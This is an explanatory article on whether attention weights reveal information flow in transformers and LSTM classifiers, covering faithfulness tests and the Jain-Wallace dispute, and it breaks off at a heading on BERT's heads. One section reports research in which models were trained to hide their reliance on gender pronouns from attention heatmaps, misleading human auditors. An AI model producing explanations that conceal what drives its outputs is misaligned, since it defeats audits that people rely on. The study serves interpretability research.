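# Reading attention weights as information flow in transformers

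## How attention moves information between tokens

A transformer is a neural network that processes text as a sequence of small units called tokens, and nearly all large language models are based on it. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. The transformer's central operation is attention. At every layer, the network computes attention weights for each position in the text. These are numbers between 0 and 1 that determine how much that position draws on each of the others. They are among the few quantities inside a language model that a person can plot over a sentence.

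Interpretability researchers often treat a plot of attention weights as a map of where information travels. On this view, called the routing reading here, a large weight between two positions means that information passed from one to the other. The idea is older than the transformer, since researchers had already read the attention in earlier translation systems as an alignment between source and target words. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that, as a side benefit, attention "could yield more interpretable models". How far the routing reading holds depends on what an attention layer computes.

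### Tokens and the residual stream

A token is a word or a fragment of one. The model first looks up a vector for each token, which is a list of 512 numbers in the original transformer and up to tens of thousands in large models. Each layer then adds its output to the vector at every position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. The stream itself does no processing. Whatever one layer adds stays available to every later layer, unless one of them cancels it by adding the opposite. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token by turning the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

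Two kinds of component add to the stream. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at one position and adds the result at the same position. An attention layer combines vectors from different positions. It has several attention heads (eight in the original design) that run in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. Vaswani and colleagues described the layer as joining the heads' results end to end and multiplying the combined vector by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this is equivalent to computing each head's output separately and adding the outputs together, so, arithmetically at least, it makes sense to study one head at a time.

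The work a model does may not divide neatly between heads. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) broke the parameters of a small four-layer language model into simple pieces and found that the pieces in attention layers typically spanned several heads.

### One head, step by step

Let x_j be the residual stream vector at position j, and let i be the position for which an attention head is computing its output. The head has four matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O, which are fixed after training.

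1. The head multiplies x_i by W_Q to get a query, and multiplies the vector at every available position by W_K to get a key for each. Queries and keys are short, 64 numbers each in the original transformer.
2. It takes the dot product of the query with each key and divides by the square root of the key's length (8, for 64 numbers). The result is a score for each position. Without the division, scores would tend to grow with the length of the keys and make training harder.
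3. It passes the scores through the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. The outputs are the attention weights, written A_ij. They are positive and sum to 1.
4. It multiplies the vector at every available position by W_V to get a value for each, and adds up the values in proportion to the weights.
5. It multiplies that sum by W_O, which expands it back to full length, and adds the result to the residual stream at position i.

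Softmax turns scores of 2, 0.75 and 0.05 for three positions into weights of about 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. In a model that predicts text from left to right, a mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. Each position therefore receives information only from itself and earlier positions.

A head's attention pattern is the full table of its weights on one input. The standard version of BERT, a transformer that Google built for analysing text, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 patterns for every input. For a passage of 122 tokens, these patterns contain more than two million weights. A single attention plot therefore shows either a selected pattern or an average of several.

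### Where a head reads and what it copies

Elhage and colleagues took the weights from step 3 as given and condensed steps 4 and 5 into one expression for the head's output:

h(x) = (A ⊗ W_O W_V) · x

Here x is the stack of residual stream vectors, one per position, and A is the attention pattern. The symbol ⊗ means that the two factors act on different sides of the stack. The matrix W_O W_V transforms the vector at each position independently and in the same way, and A then mixes the transformed vectors across positions in the proportions given by its rows. The result is the same if the mixing is done first.

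A head therefore has two separable parts. The query and key matrices make up the QK circuit, which produces A and so determines where the head reads. The value and output matrices make up the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from those positions. To illustrate the separation, Elhage and colleagues imagine running a model once to record every attention pattern, then running it again with those patterns frozen. If the model has only attention layers, and normalisation is ignored, the output scores of the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, because the only nonlinear step was computing the attention patterns.

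*Legible-by-Construction* (2026) still uses this split, describing the QK circuit as "already legible", because anyone can plot an attention pattern, and the OV circuit as the opaque half, because the numbers in a value vector need not correspond to anything a person could name. This slightly overstates how legible the QK circuit is. The plot shows the result of matching queries with keys, but the reasons for the match lie in the two residual stream vectors, which earlier layers have usually altered.

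### Why attention looks like routing

The structure of a standard transformer gives good reason to read attention as routing. MLPs and the normalisation before each layer work on each position separately, so attention is "the only operation that moves information from one token position to another" (*Sightline*, 2026). *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) accordingly treats each attention weight as an edge in a graph that connects positions. If a name early in a prompt changes the prediction at the end, its influence must have moved between positions through some attention head.

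This argument establishes only that a route exists. Softmax gives every permitted position a weight above zero, so every earlier position has an open edge to every later one, in every head of every layer. The argument does not show that the edge with the largest weight was the one that mattered. It also depends on the architecture. *Sightline* notes that in hybrid models, state-space layers take the place of some of the attention layers and can carry information between positions too. Some models compute no attention weights at all.

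### A large weight can carry little

A head's output is a weighted sum of vectors, and in such a sum the size of a term depends on the vector as well as on the weight. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the product of the two: the attention weight times the length of the transformed value vector, meaning the vector after W_V and W_O have acted on it. Take an invented head at the last token of "the red door":

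| Source token | Attention weight | Length of transformed value vector | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| red | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| door | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

In this head, "red" contributes the most, nearly six times as much as "the", even though it has less than a third of the weight. A plot of the head's attention weights would still show a strong line from "door" to "the".

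The invented numbers are extreme. In BERT, Kobayashi and colleagues found that the length of these vectors typically varied by about 22 percent around a head's average, which would seldom reverse a ranking of 0.7 over 0.2. Some heads varied much more, and in the most variable one the longest vector was about thirteen times as long as the shortest.

The direction of each contribution matters as well as its length, because vectors can cancel. Suppose the contributions of "the" and "red" point the same way and that of "door" points the opposite way. The output then has length 0.07 + 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.37, of which "the" supplies 19 percent, "red" 108 percent and "door" minus 27 percent. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) defines such a measure as the attention weight, times the length of the transformed value vector relative to that of the output, times the cosine of the angle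 between the two vectors. A negative value means that the token's contribution points against the output's direction.

They compared the measure with raw attention weights, and with versions that use length alone, on four open models of seven to eight billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. For each measure, they ranked the tokens, set the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens to zero at every layer, and recorded how much worse the model became at predicting text. A good measure should rank tokens higher when removing them does more damage. The full measure performed best and raw weights performed worst. The comparison left out tokens whose vectors pointed in almost the same direction as the start-of-text marker's, because removing those tokens does more damage than their meaning would explain.

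### A position is not a word

Attention plots label each position with its token, but attention heads operate on residual stream vectors. After the first layer, the vector at a position already contains information from other tokens. For example, a head in layer 10 that attends to the position of "door" may be collecting information that an earlier head moved there from "red".

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured how much BERT mixes information between tokens. They used gradients to estimate how sensitive the vector at each position was to a small change in each input token, and expressed each sensitivity as a share of the total for that vector. The median share from the token at the vector's own position was 30.6 percent after the first layer. It fell to 14.4 percent at layer 6 and 10.7 percent after the last layer.

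The word labels on the plot are still mostly right about which word each position chiefly represents. The sentences averaged 58 tokens, so an even mixture would have left each token contributing less than 2 percent to a position. At layer 6, a token was still the largest single contributor to its own position in 82 percent of cases, and in the last two layers it was in 70 percent. Brunner and colleagues could also recover the original token from the final-layer vector 93 percent of the time with a simple linear map. However, the labels don't show what other tokens contribute to a position, which in the upper layers is most of its content.

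### Three claims about a weight

The statement that a model "attends to" a word can mean several things, and they need different evidence.

Treating attention weights as information flow may mean that the weights show which positions a head reads from. In this narrow sense the claim is true by construction, since the weights are the proportions in which the head mixes its value vectors. But the weight on a position doesn't show whether the head got anything important from it.

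More often people mean that the weight shows how important an input word is. This is true only if the weight tracks the size of the contribution and the position represents the word. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tested the claim on a six-layer transformer they had trained to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced the input tokens one at a time with a blank and measured the change in the prediction. In the first layer, attention weights agreed fairly well with this measure of importance, with an average rank correlation of 0.69. The correlation was 0.10 in the second layer and slightly negative in the next two. It varied widely between sentences in all four layers.

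The most ambitious claim, that the weight shows what caused the output, can fail even when a token contributes a lot to one head's output. That contribution may make no difference to the prediction if later layers ignore it or another head supplies the same information. Brunner and colleagues proved a related result. Each head of BERT uses value vectors of only 64 numbers, so in a text longer than 65 tokens some of these vectors are combinations of others, and in general infinitely many attention patterns would give exactly the same output. The proof does not affect the claim about where a head reads, because the model did compute one particular pattern. But it does mean that part of a pattern can have no effect on the output, and a plot does not show which part.

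### Testing an explanation

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. The claim about causes has to meet the standard of faithfulness. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive but wrong account of how the model arrived at it. They argue that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies and someone can always find an input on which it fails.

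Tests of faithfulness usually intervene on the model. The simplest method is ablation, which removes the output of a component, such as one attention head, to see what changes. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, but zero has no special meaning inside the network, and later layers may receive a vector unlike any they received in training. Mean ablation instead uses the component's average output over a set of texts. As *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, this deletes the information that varies across those texts and keeps what is common to them, so the result depends on the choice of texts.

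Activation patching is more selective. It replaces an internal value with the value the same component had on another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal values, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrites one component's output with the saved version, and checks whether the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Both prompts are English sentences about a landmark's location, so a shift suggests that the component handles information about which landmark it is.

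Putting values from the altered prompt into the original run tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, while putting original values into the altered run tests whether that component is sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these are separate questions. For example, if either of two heads can supply the answer, corrupting one changes nothing, and an experimenter who tries the heads one at a time would conclude that neither is involved.

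## Text classifiers and the dispute over attention as explanation

Attention entered language processing in 2014, when Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio proposed it for machine translation so that a system could draw on different source words for each word it produced. Researchers soon added it to text classifiers and began to illustrate their results with heatmaps of texts such as film reviews or medical notes, in which darker shading marks the words with larger attention weights. Readers took the darkest words as the reasons for the classification. De-Arteaga and colleagues relied on this interpretation in 2019 when they checked an occupation classifier for gender bias, writing that the weights "indicate which tokens are most predictive".

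In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) noted that, to their knowledge, nobody had formally tested the assumption behind such heatmaps. Their tests counted against it and started a dispute over what an explanation has to do. Most of the experiments use small classifiers that are not transformers, and the design of those classifiers affects what the results mean.

### A classifier with one attention layer

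The main model in the dispute is a bidirectional LSTM (long short-term memory network) with an attention layer on top. An LSTM reads a text one word at a time and updates a running vector at each step. The bidirectional version makes one pass from each end and joins the two vectors at every position. The joined vector is the position's hidden state, and it can depend on every word in the text. The classifier works as follows:

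1. The LSTM turns the T words of a text into hidden states h_1 to h_T.
2. The attention layer gives each hidden state a score, usually by passing it through a small learned network.
3. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights α_1 to α_T, and the layer adds up the hidden states in proportion to them.
4. A final layer converts that sum into a probability for each class.

Attention is easier to read in an LSTM classifier than in a transformer in two respects. The classifier produces one list of weights per text, whereas BERT produces 144 tables, so nobody has to choose which head to plot. Its final layer also receives only the weighted sum. Attention is harder to read in another respect, because the LSTM has already moved information along the text before the attention layer computes any weights.

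### Comparing the weights with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights faithfully explained a prediction, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

They used two measures for the first test. The gradient measures how fast the output changes when a word's input changes slightly, with the attention weights held fixed. Leave-one-out deletes each word in turn and records the change in the output. They compared both with the attention weights using Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair of words in two rankings. A tau of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no relation. Ignoring ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + tau) / 2.

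| Task | Gradients, LSTM | Leave-one-out, LSTM | Gradients, averaging encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews: negative / positive | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.30 / 0.31 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups posts: baseball / hockey | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.05 / 0.14 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| AG News articles: world / business | 0.42 / 0.35 | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.77 / 0.75 |
| Hospital discharge summaries: no diabetes / diabetes | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.44 / 0.38 | 0.68 / 0.68 |

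Each cell gives the average for the two classes. On IMDB, attention and gradients ranked about 68 percent of word pairs in the same order. On 20 Newsgroups the figure was 54 to 57 percent, only slightly above the 50 percent expected by chance.

For the last column, Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a simpler encoder that transforms each word separately, so each position's vector depends only on the word at that position. The attention layer averages these vectors in proportion to its weights. With this encoder, attention and gradients ordered about 83 percent of pairs on IMDB the same way. Jain and Wallace suspected that the LSTM's recurrence caused the problem, because any word may influence the vector at any position, but the heatmap assigns each position's weight to a single word.

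Kendall's tau compares the order of every pair of tokens, and an average IMDB review has 179 tokens, most of them irrelevant to the classification. Jain and Wallace conceded that noise in the order of these irrelevant tokens could lower the score. But the same noise should have affected all the comparisons, and gradients still agreed with leave-one-out better than attention did, by more than 0.2 on average. Jain and Wallace left open whether attention correctly identifies the few most important words, and they didn't treat gradients or leave-one-out as the true measure of importance. Their main critics, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), found this part of the work convincing in *Attention is not not Explanation*.

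### Different weights, same prediction

The second test was more contentious. Jain and Wallace kept a trained model's hidden states fixed, shuffled the attention weights among the positions 100 times, and took the median change in the output. In many texts the change was small even though the original weights were concentrated on a few words. For example, one negative film review ends by calling the film a waste of time, and the original attention heatmap highlights "waste". Shuffling the weights for this review changed the output by a median of 0.006.

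Jain and Wallace also used an optimiser to find, for each text, weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the predicted probability by no more than 0.01. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights with no overlap. The divergence often came close to that maximum. For the film review, they found weights that highlighted "was" instead of "waste" and gave the same prediction, a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. They concluded that attributing the prediction to "waste" was misleading, because the two words could not both be responsible.

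Diabetes was an exception. When the model predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the prediction greatly, and the search found only alternative weights close to the originals. Jain and Wallace suggested that a few words in the discharge summary are near-certain signs of diabetes, so the prediction drops when attention moves off them. For patients without the diagnosis, the weights could be changed almost freely with little effect on the prediction.

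The arithmetic of the model helps to explain both results. Before the last step, which squeezes the output into a probability, a binary classifier computes

score = w · (Σ α_t h_t) + b = Σ α_t (w · h_t + b)

where w and b belong to the final layer. The two sides are equal because the weights sum to 1. The model's score is therefore a weighted average of the scores that the hidden states would receive individually. Suppose three hidden states would score 3.9, 4.0 and 4.2. Every possible set of weights then gives a probability between 0.980 and 0.985, which is well within the limit of 0.01. If the scores were 4, 0 and 0, moving all the weight from the first state to the second would take the probability from 0.98 to 0.5.

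The tests therefore measure how evenly the LSTM has spread the information behind its prediction across the hidden states. They show that it often made little difference which hidden state the final layer used. They don't show that the word "waste" was unimportant, because the LSTM had processed "waste" when it computed the hidden state at "was".

Jain and Wallace acknowledged several limits of their work. The trained attention layer might never produce the weights that their search found, and a prediction may have more than one good explanation. They had also tested only a few kinds of attention, mostly on recurrent models, and had not tested any translation systems.

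### Wiegreffe and Pinter's objections

Wiegreffe and Pinter made two arguments against the second test. In the first, which they called "Attention Distribution is not a Primitive", they argued that a model's attention weights come from a component trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had bypassed that component and substituted new weights separately for each text. They had not shown that any trained model would produce such weights, so Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that these could not count as an equally good explanation of what a model does.

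Wiegreffe and Pinter's second objection was "Existence does not Entail Exclusivity", meaning that attention can provide an explanation without providing the only one. They added that alternatives are bound to exist when a classifier combines 179 weighted terms into one number, especially if the search for them can be run separately on each text.

The first objection is a strong reason not to treat the alternative weights as rival explanations, but a weaker reason to reject the experiment as a causal test. Ablating a component also puts the model into a state it would not reach by itself, yet the experimenter still learns whether the output depends on that component. Similarly, if the weights can change completely while the prediction stays the same, the particular weights did not determine the prediction, even though the experimenter supplied the new ones.

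### Four tests of learned weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own and reported most results as F1 scores. An F1 score combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives that the model finds, and a perfect score is 1.

They first tested whether the classifiers needed attention at all by training versions with equal weights on every hidden state. Compared with learned attention, the F1 score fell from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDB and from 0.775 to 0.706 on Diabetes. It fell only from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups and from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News, so they dropped both datasets, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". This somewhat weakens the evidence from Jain and Wallace's lowest correlations, which came from 20 Newsgroups, but does not affect the modest correlations on IMDB and Diabetes.

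The second test measured how much attention weights vary by chance. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of short film-review excerpts, the models produced similar weights. On the Diabetes dataset, the weights for patients without the diagnosis varied considerably between models, which makes it less surprising that alternative weights were easy to find for those patients.

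For the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter built a diagnostic network that processes each word with no access to its neighbours. They trained it with attention weights imposed from outside, including the LSTM's, and measured how well it classified. If the LSTM's weights were arbitrary, they should be of little use to another model. For the fourth test, they trained a complete LSTM model, the adversary, to match the original model's predictions while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. This met their own objection, since a single trained model now produced the alternative weights for every text. They then imposed the adversary's weights on the diagnostic network too.

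| Weights imposed on the diagnostic network | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Weights the network learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Weights from the original LSTM model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original LSTM's weights helped the diagnostic network more than the weights it learned itself. On IMDB and SST, the adversary's weights were worse than equal weights. Only on Anemia, where the task is to tell chronic from acute cases, did the adversary's weights do as well as the originals. Wiegreffe and Pinter attributed this to the task having more positive than negative cases and a few highly indicative words. The adversary's weights were also closer to the originals on this task, with an average divergence of 0.58, compared with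 more than 0.61 on the others.

The adversary's results support Jain and Wallace in one respect, because they show that a trained model can classify reviews as well as the original while producing almost entirely different heatmaps. On IMDB, the adversary had an F1 score of 0.905 at a divergence of 0.615, which is close to the maximum. Diabetes was harder, and F1 fell to 0.690 at a divergence of 0.646. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that attention weights are easy to manipulate on most of these tasks, but thought the text-by-text search made this look much easier than it is.

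Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, pointed out a weakness in the fourth test. The adversary learns to copy the original model's predictions, including its mistakes, which may push it towards the same patterns in the data. A large divergence is also ambiguous, because an experimenter who doesn't know which words could justify the answer can't tell whether the adversary has found a bad explanation or a second good one.

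### How an LSTM spreads the evidence

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether attention weights identified important inputs to the attention layer itself, a lower standard than identifying important words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1 so that the final layer would not receive an unusually short vector, and recorded the effect on the classification.

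In one set of models, the last attention layer assigned weights to sentences, typically ten or fewer per text. Removing the sentence with the largest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one. When removing only one of the two changed the model's decision, it was usually the sentence with the largest weight. But in 84 to 90 percent of texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the decision. Redundancy may be part of the reason, since several sentences in a question about sport can each reveal its topic.

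Serrano and Smith then removed items in order of attention weight, largest first, until the decision changed. With a good ranking, this should take few removals. Ranking by attention usually took fewer removals than a random order, but ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight took fewer still. In every model with an encoder that mixes neighbouring words, the gradient order took fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. In some models, the decision didn't change until nearly all the hidden states had been removed.

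Changing a model's decision took more removals when its encoder mixed information more widely between words. Models with recurrent encoders required the most removals, models whose encoders combined each word only with its close neighbours required fewer, and models with no encoder required the fewest. In models with no encoder, attention ranked importance about as well as gradients, or better. This agrees with Jain and Wallace's result for the averaging encoder, which they obtained by a different method on mostly different data.

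Tutek and Šnajder measured the spreading directly. They passed each hidden state through the final layer as though it had all the attention, and recorded the resulting probability of the predicted class when the prediction was correct. On AG News the average was 0.887, where 0.5 would mean no preference between the two classes. A typical hidden state, even at an unremarkable word, therefore strongly favored the predicted class on its own.

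They then trained models with a penalty on the distance between each hidden state and the embedding of its word, the vector that represents the word before the LSTM reads the text. On AG News the average fell to 0.615, while the F1 score dropped by less than one point on a 100-point scale. The predictions also depended more on the attention weights. On IMDB, shuffling the weights lowered F1 by 13.4 points in the ordinary model and 43.3 in the penalised one. Adding layers to the ordinary LSTM made its predictions depend less on the weights, and with three layers shuffling lowered F1 by only 1.4 points.

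Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, collected the hidden states that received the largest attention weight in each text, then those that received the second largest, and so on. They estimated how much information each group contained about the model's output. With a bidirectional LSTM and the kind of attention Jain and Wallace mainly used, groups with higher weights tended to be more informative, but the order was unreliable when the weights were close together. Because the method pools many texts, it supports a general tendency but doesn't show whether any single heatmap is accurate.

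### Training a model to hide what it uses

All of these experiments concern models that nobody had trained to mislead, apart from the adversary. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, considered a developer who wants a model to use certain words without showing it. They marked a set of forbidden words in each text and added a penalty to the training objective:

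penalty = −λ log(1 − total attention weight on forbidden words)

The penalty is zero when the forbidden words receive no attention, and it grows without limit as their share of the attention approaches 100%. λ sets the strength of the penalty.

In one task, the model had to identify the gender of a biography's subject, which Pruthi and colleagues had labelled using the pronouns in the text. An LSTM classifier got every biography right and put 96.8 percent of its attention on the pronouns. Without the pronouns, its accuracy was 63.3 percent. After training with the penalty, it again got every biography right, but the pronouns received less than a millionth of one percent of the attention. The model must still have been using them, since nothing else in the text allowed such accuracy.

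Wiegreffe and Pinter's first objection does not apply here, because the model computes the misleading weights itself. When Pruthi and colleagues set the remaining attention on pronouns to exactly zero, the LSTM still classified more than 99 percent of biographies correctly, because it had passed the pronouns' information to the hidden states of neighbouring words. A simpler model without an LSTM could not pass information between words, and its accuracy fell to about 50 percent in the same test. It had learned vectors of much larger magnitude for the pronouns, which offset their small attention weights.

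The method did not always work. In a sentiment task where each film review came with an irrelevant sentence from Wikipedia and the whole review was forbidden, the LSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9 to 60.6 percent.

To test whether the altered heatmaps would fool people, Pruthi and colleagues showed three graduate students 50 predictions from each of several models that distinguished physicians from surgeons. All the models had about the same accuracy and relied on gender. The students judged that gender had influenced 66 percent of the predictions when they saw the ordinary model's heatmaps, but none when they saw the penalised model's. They also rated how well the highlighted words captured the factors behind the predictions, and gave the penalised model's heatmaps a slightly lower score than the ordinary ones, 2.67 out of 4 compared with 3.00. The study is tiny, though the students agreed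 almost perfectly. The result matters for audits like the one by De-Arteaga and colleagues, because a heatmap without gendered words is poor evidence that a model ignores gender if its developer had a reason to produce that heatmap.

### Weights that carry information themselves

Training can also produce misleading weights without a penalty that encourages them. In *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, Bai, Liang and colleagues (2021) argued that attention weights can act as a signal to later layers, an effect they called a combinatorial shortcut. In their extreme example, an attention layer puts all its weight on the first word of every positive text and the last word of every negative one. Later layers can then determine the class from the position of the weight, whatever the words are.

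One experiment added four meaningless tokens, A, B, C and D, to every IMDB review. The attention layer computed its weights from the whole review, but it could place them only on these four tokens and the review's first five. Since the extra tokens were the same in every review, an attention layer that picked out informative words should have ignored them. In one version of the model, the four tokens received 68.3 percent of the attention in positive reviews, nearly all of it on A, and 93.5 percent in negative reviews, nearly all of it on B, C and D. The attention layer was passing the class it had detected to the later layers through its choice between A and the other three tokens.

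The design encouraged the shortcut because information from the rest of the review could reach the later layers only through the attention weights. The experiment therefore shows that a network can learn this behaviour, but not how common it is in ordinary classifiers. Bai and colleagues proposed two remedies. One first trains the later layers on random attention weights, then freezes those layers and trains the attention layer, so the two can't develop a shared code during training. The other reweights the training examples so that the attention weights alone are less predictive of the class.

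Their result also complicates Wiegreffe and Pinter's diagnostic test. The LSTM had processed the whole text before producing the weights that helped the diagnostic network so much. Those weights may have helped partly because they encoded information about the class, and not only because they highlighted important words.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

Part of the disagreement was over the meaning of "explanation". Jain and Wallace asked whether attention is a faithful explanation, meaning that it shows why a model made a prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that some researchers use the word for any plausible account of a decision, like the reasons people give for their actions afterwards without knowing what happened in their brains. Under that definition, finding a different heatmap that gives the same prediction doesn't count against the first. The right test would be to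 ask people whether a heatmap makes sense to them, which Jain and Wallace had not done.

Wiegreffe and Pinter largely agreed with their opponents on the stricter definition, though the two papers' titles suggest more disagreement. They wrote that if a model can produce very different weights for the same prediction, analysing its attention does not reveal how it gets from inputs to outputs. They said their results should make anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation" cautious.

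Plausibility is a weak defence of heatmaps, though. The students in Pruthi and colleagues' study found the altered heatmaps nearly as convincing as the ordinary ones, and were wrong about the model. Plausibility is also easy to confuse with faithfulness. Tutek and Šnajder set out to make attention faithful, but used a human reader's judgement to define which words a faithful heatmap should highlight. A heatmap would fail that standard if it accurately showed that the model relied on an absurd clue.

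In LSTM classifiers, attention weights agree only modestly with other measures of a word's importance. This was Jain and Wallace's first finding, and it held up best in the dispute. The stronger suggestion that the weights are arbitrary did not hold up, since they help a separate network to classify and tend to fall on the more informative hidden states. Whether alternative weights matter depends on how "explanation" is defined. They are not a problem if an explanation only has to be plausible, but they count against the claim that the original weights caused the output.

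### From LSTMs to language models

Serrano and Smith warned that their results might not hold for models with many heads or with attention between all positions, and transformers have both. The main cause of the problem is also present in transformers, whose earlier attention layers mix information between words much as recurrence does. But shuffling the weights of an LSTM's only attention layer has no exact counterpart in a transformer, where the residual stream carries information past every layer and many heads work in parallel.

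The only transformer Pruthi and colleagues tested was a version of BERT, which they altered by blocking attention between forbidden and permitted words so that only the position used for classification could draw on both. On the gender task, the largest share of attention that any head gave to the pronouns fell from 99.7 percent to less than 0.001 percent, while accuracy fell only from 100 to 99.9 percent. Accuracy without the pronouns was 72.8 percent. Training can therefore produce misleading weights in a transformer too, even when the developer expects an auditor to inspect every head.

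Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, extended the dispute to models that generate text. They raised the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation by a fixed amount in every head of four language models, the largest with 3.2 billion parameters. The strongest setting increased the attention these tokens received by 16 to 24 percent. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant benefit. OPT-1.3B improved at short distances and got worse at longer ones. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse, though it was tested in only two runs. By contrast, inserting commas near clause boundaries damaged predictions less than inserting random words. Dangal and Shakya concluded that these tokens matter because of the information that accumulates at their positions, and that the amount of attention they receive is largely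 a by-product.

That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the extra attention only between tokens five positions apart, while many of the null results concern distances of 40 to 90. Wiegreffe and Pinter's first objection also applies, because a uniform push on every head produces weights that the model never learned to use. Dangal and Shakya also argued that how quickly attention fades with distance does not predict how well a model retrieves facts, since OPT-1.3B beat LLaMA-3.2-1B by 84.0 to 58.5 percent at 80 tokens. But this comparison fits the idea they reject, because attention fades more slowly in OPT-1.3B.

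Other recent work finds that the answer varies with the model and the test. *ICE* (2026) measured how often attention-based explanations for seven language models won its comparisons. On IMDB, when the test deleted words, the win rate was 44.0 percent for GPT-2 and 94.9 percent for Qwen 2.5-7B. The type of test could matter as much as the model. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, the win rate for Llama 3.2-3B was 86.4 percent under deletion and 42.6 percent under the other test, retrieval.

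Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, partly defend the use of attention as explanation. They defined a part of a prompt as influential if removing it (ablation) makes the language model's answer less likely. Averaging attention weights over all heads is a common shortcut for estimating this influence, but they found it quite inaccurate for Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft. In one example, the model had to find a player's shortest field goal in a report of an American football game. A head in layer 19 attended to the lengths of the player's three field goals, while two other heads attended to apparently unrelated parts of the report. Averaging mixes the useful head's weights with those of the others.

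Their method instead learns how much to rely on each head. For each of 2,000 training examples, they removed a random half of the input 32 times and recorded how likely the model still was to give the original answer. They then fitted one coefficient per head so that the sum of the attention weights, each multiplied by its head's coefficient, predicted these effects. With these coefficients, they could score the parts of a new prompt from its attention weights alone.

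Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimated which text influenced a model's answer from its attention weights, using learned coefficients that set how much each head counts. On Phi-3.5-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, this worked about as well as running dozens of ablations on every new example, and better than gradients or plain averaging. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. The attention weights of these models therefore contain usable evidence about which text influenced an answer, but learning the coefficients took 64,000 runs with parts of the input removed.

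## BERT's attention heads: grammar, pruning and tracing across layers

Averaging attention over all heads hides what individual heads do. Researchers made the first large-scale attempts to read a transformer's heads one by one in 2019, and many of them studied BERT, which Google had released the year before. In the best-known study, *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) compared all 144 heads with the grammar of English sentences. BERT is now old, small and built differently from current chatbots, but surveys still cite the results. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) cites them as evidence that individual heads specialise in linguistic functions.

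### Attention in both directions

Google trained BERT on 3.3 billion tokens of English text with two tasks, filling in hidden words and predicting whether the second half of the input followed the first half or came from somewhere else. Developers then train it further on a specific task, such as classifying film reviews. Every input starts with a classification marker, whose final vector usually feeds the classifier, and a separator marker follows each passage.

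BERT has no mask on later positions because the words after a gap help to fill it as much as the words before. In "the red door", a BERT head can link "the" forward to "door", while a head in a model that predicts text from left to right can only link "door" back to "the". Many of the patterns Clark and colleagues found run forwards, so they can't exist in the same form in GPT-2 or most later language models.

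### Matching heads to grammatical relations

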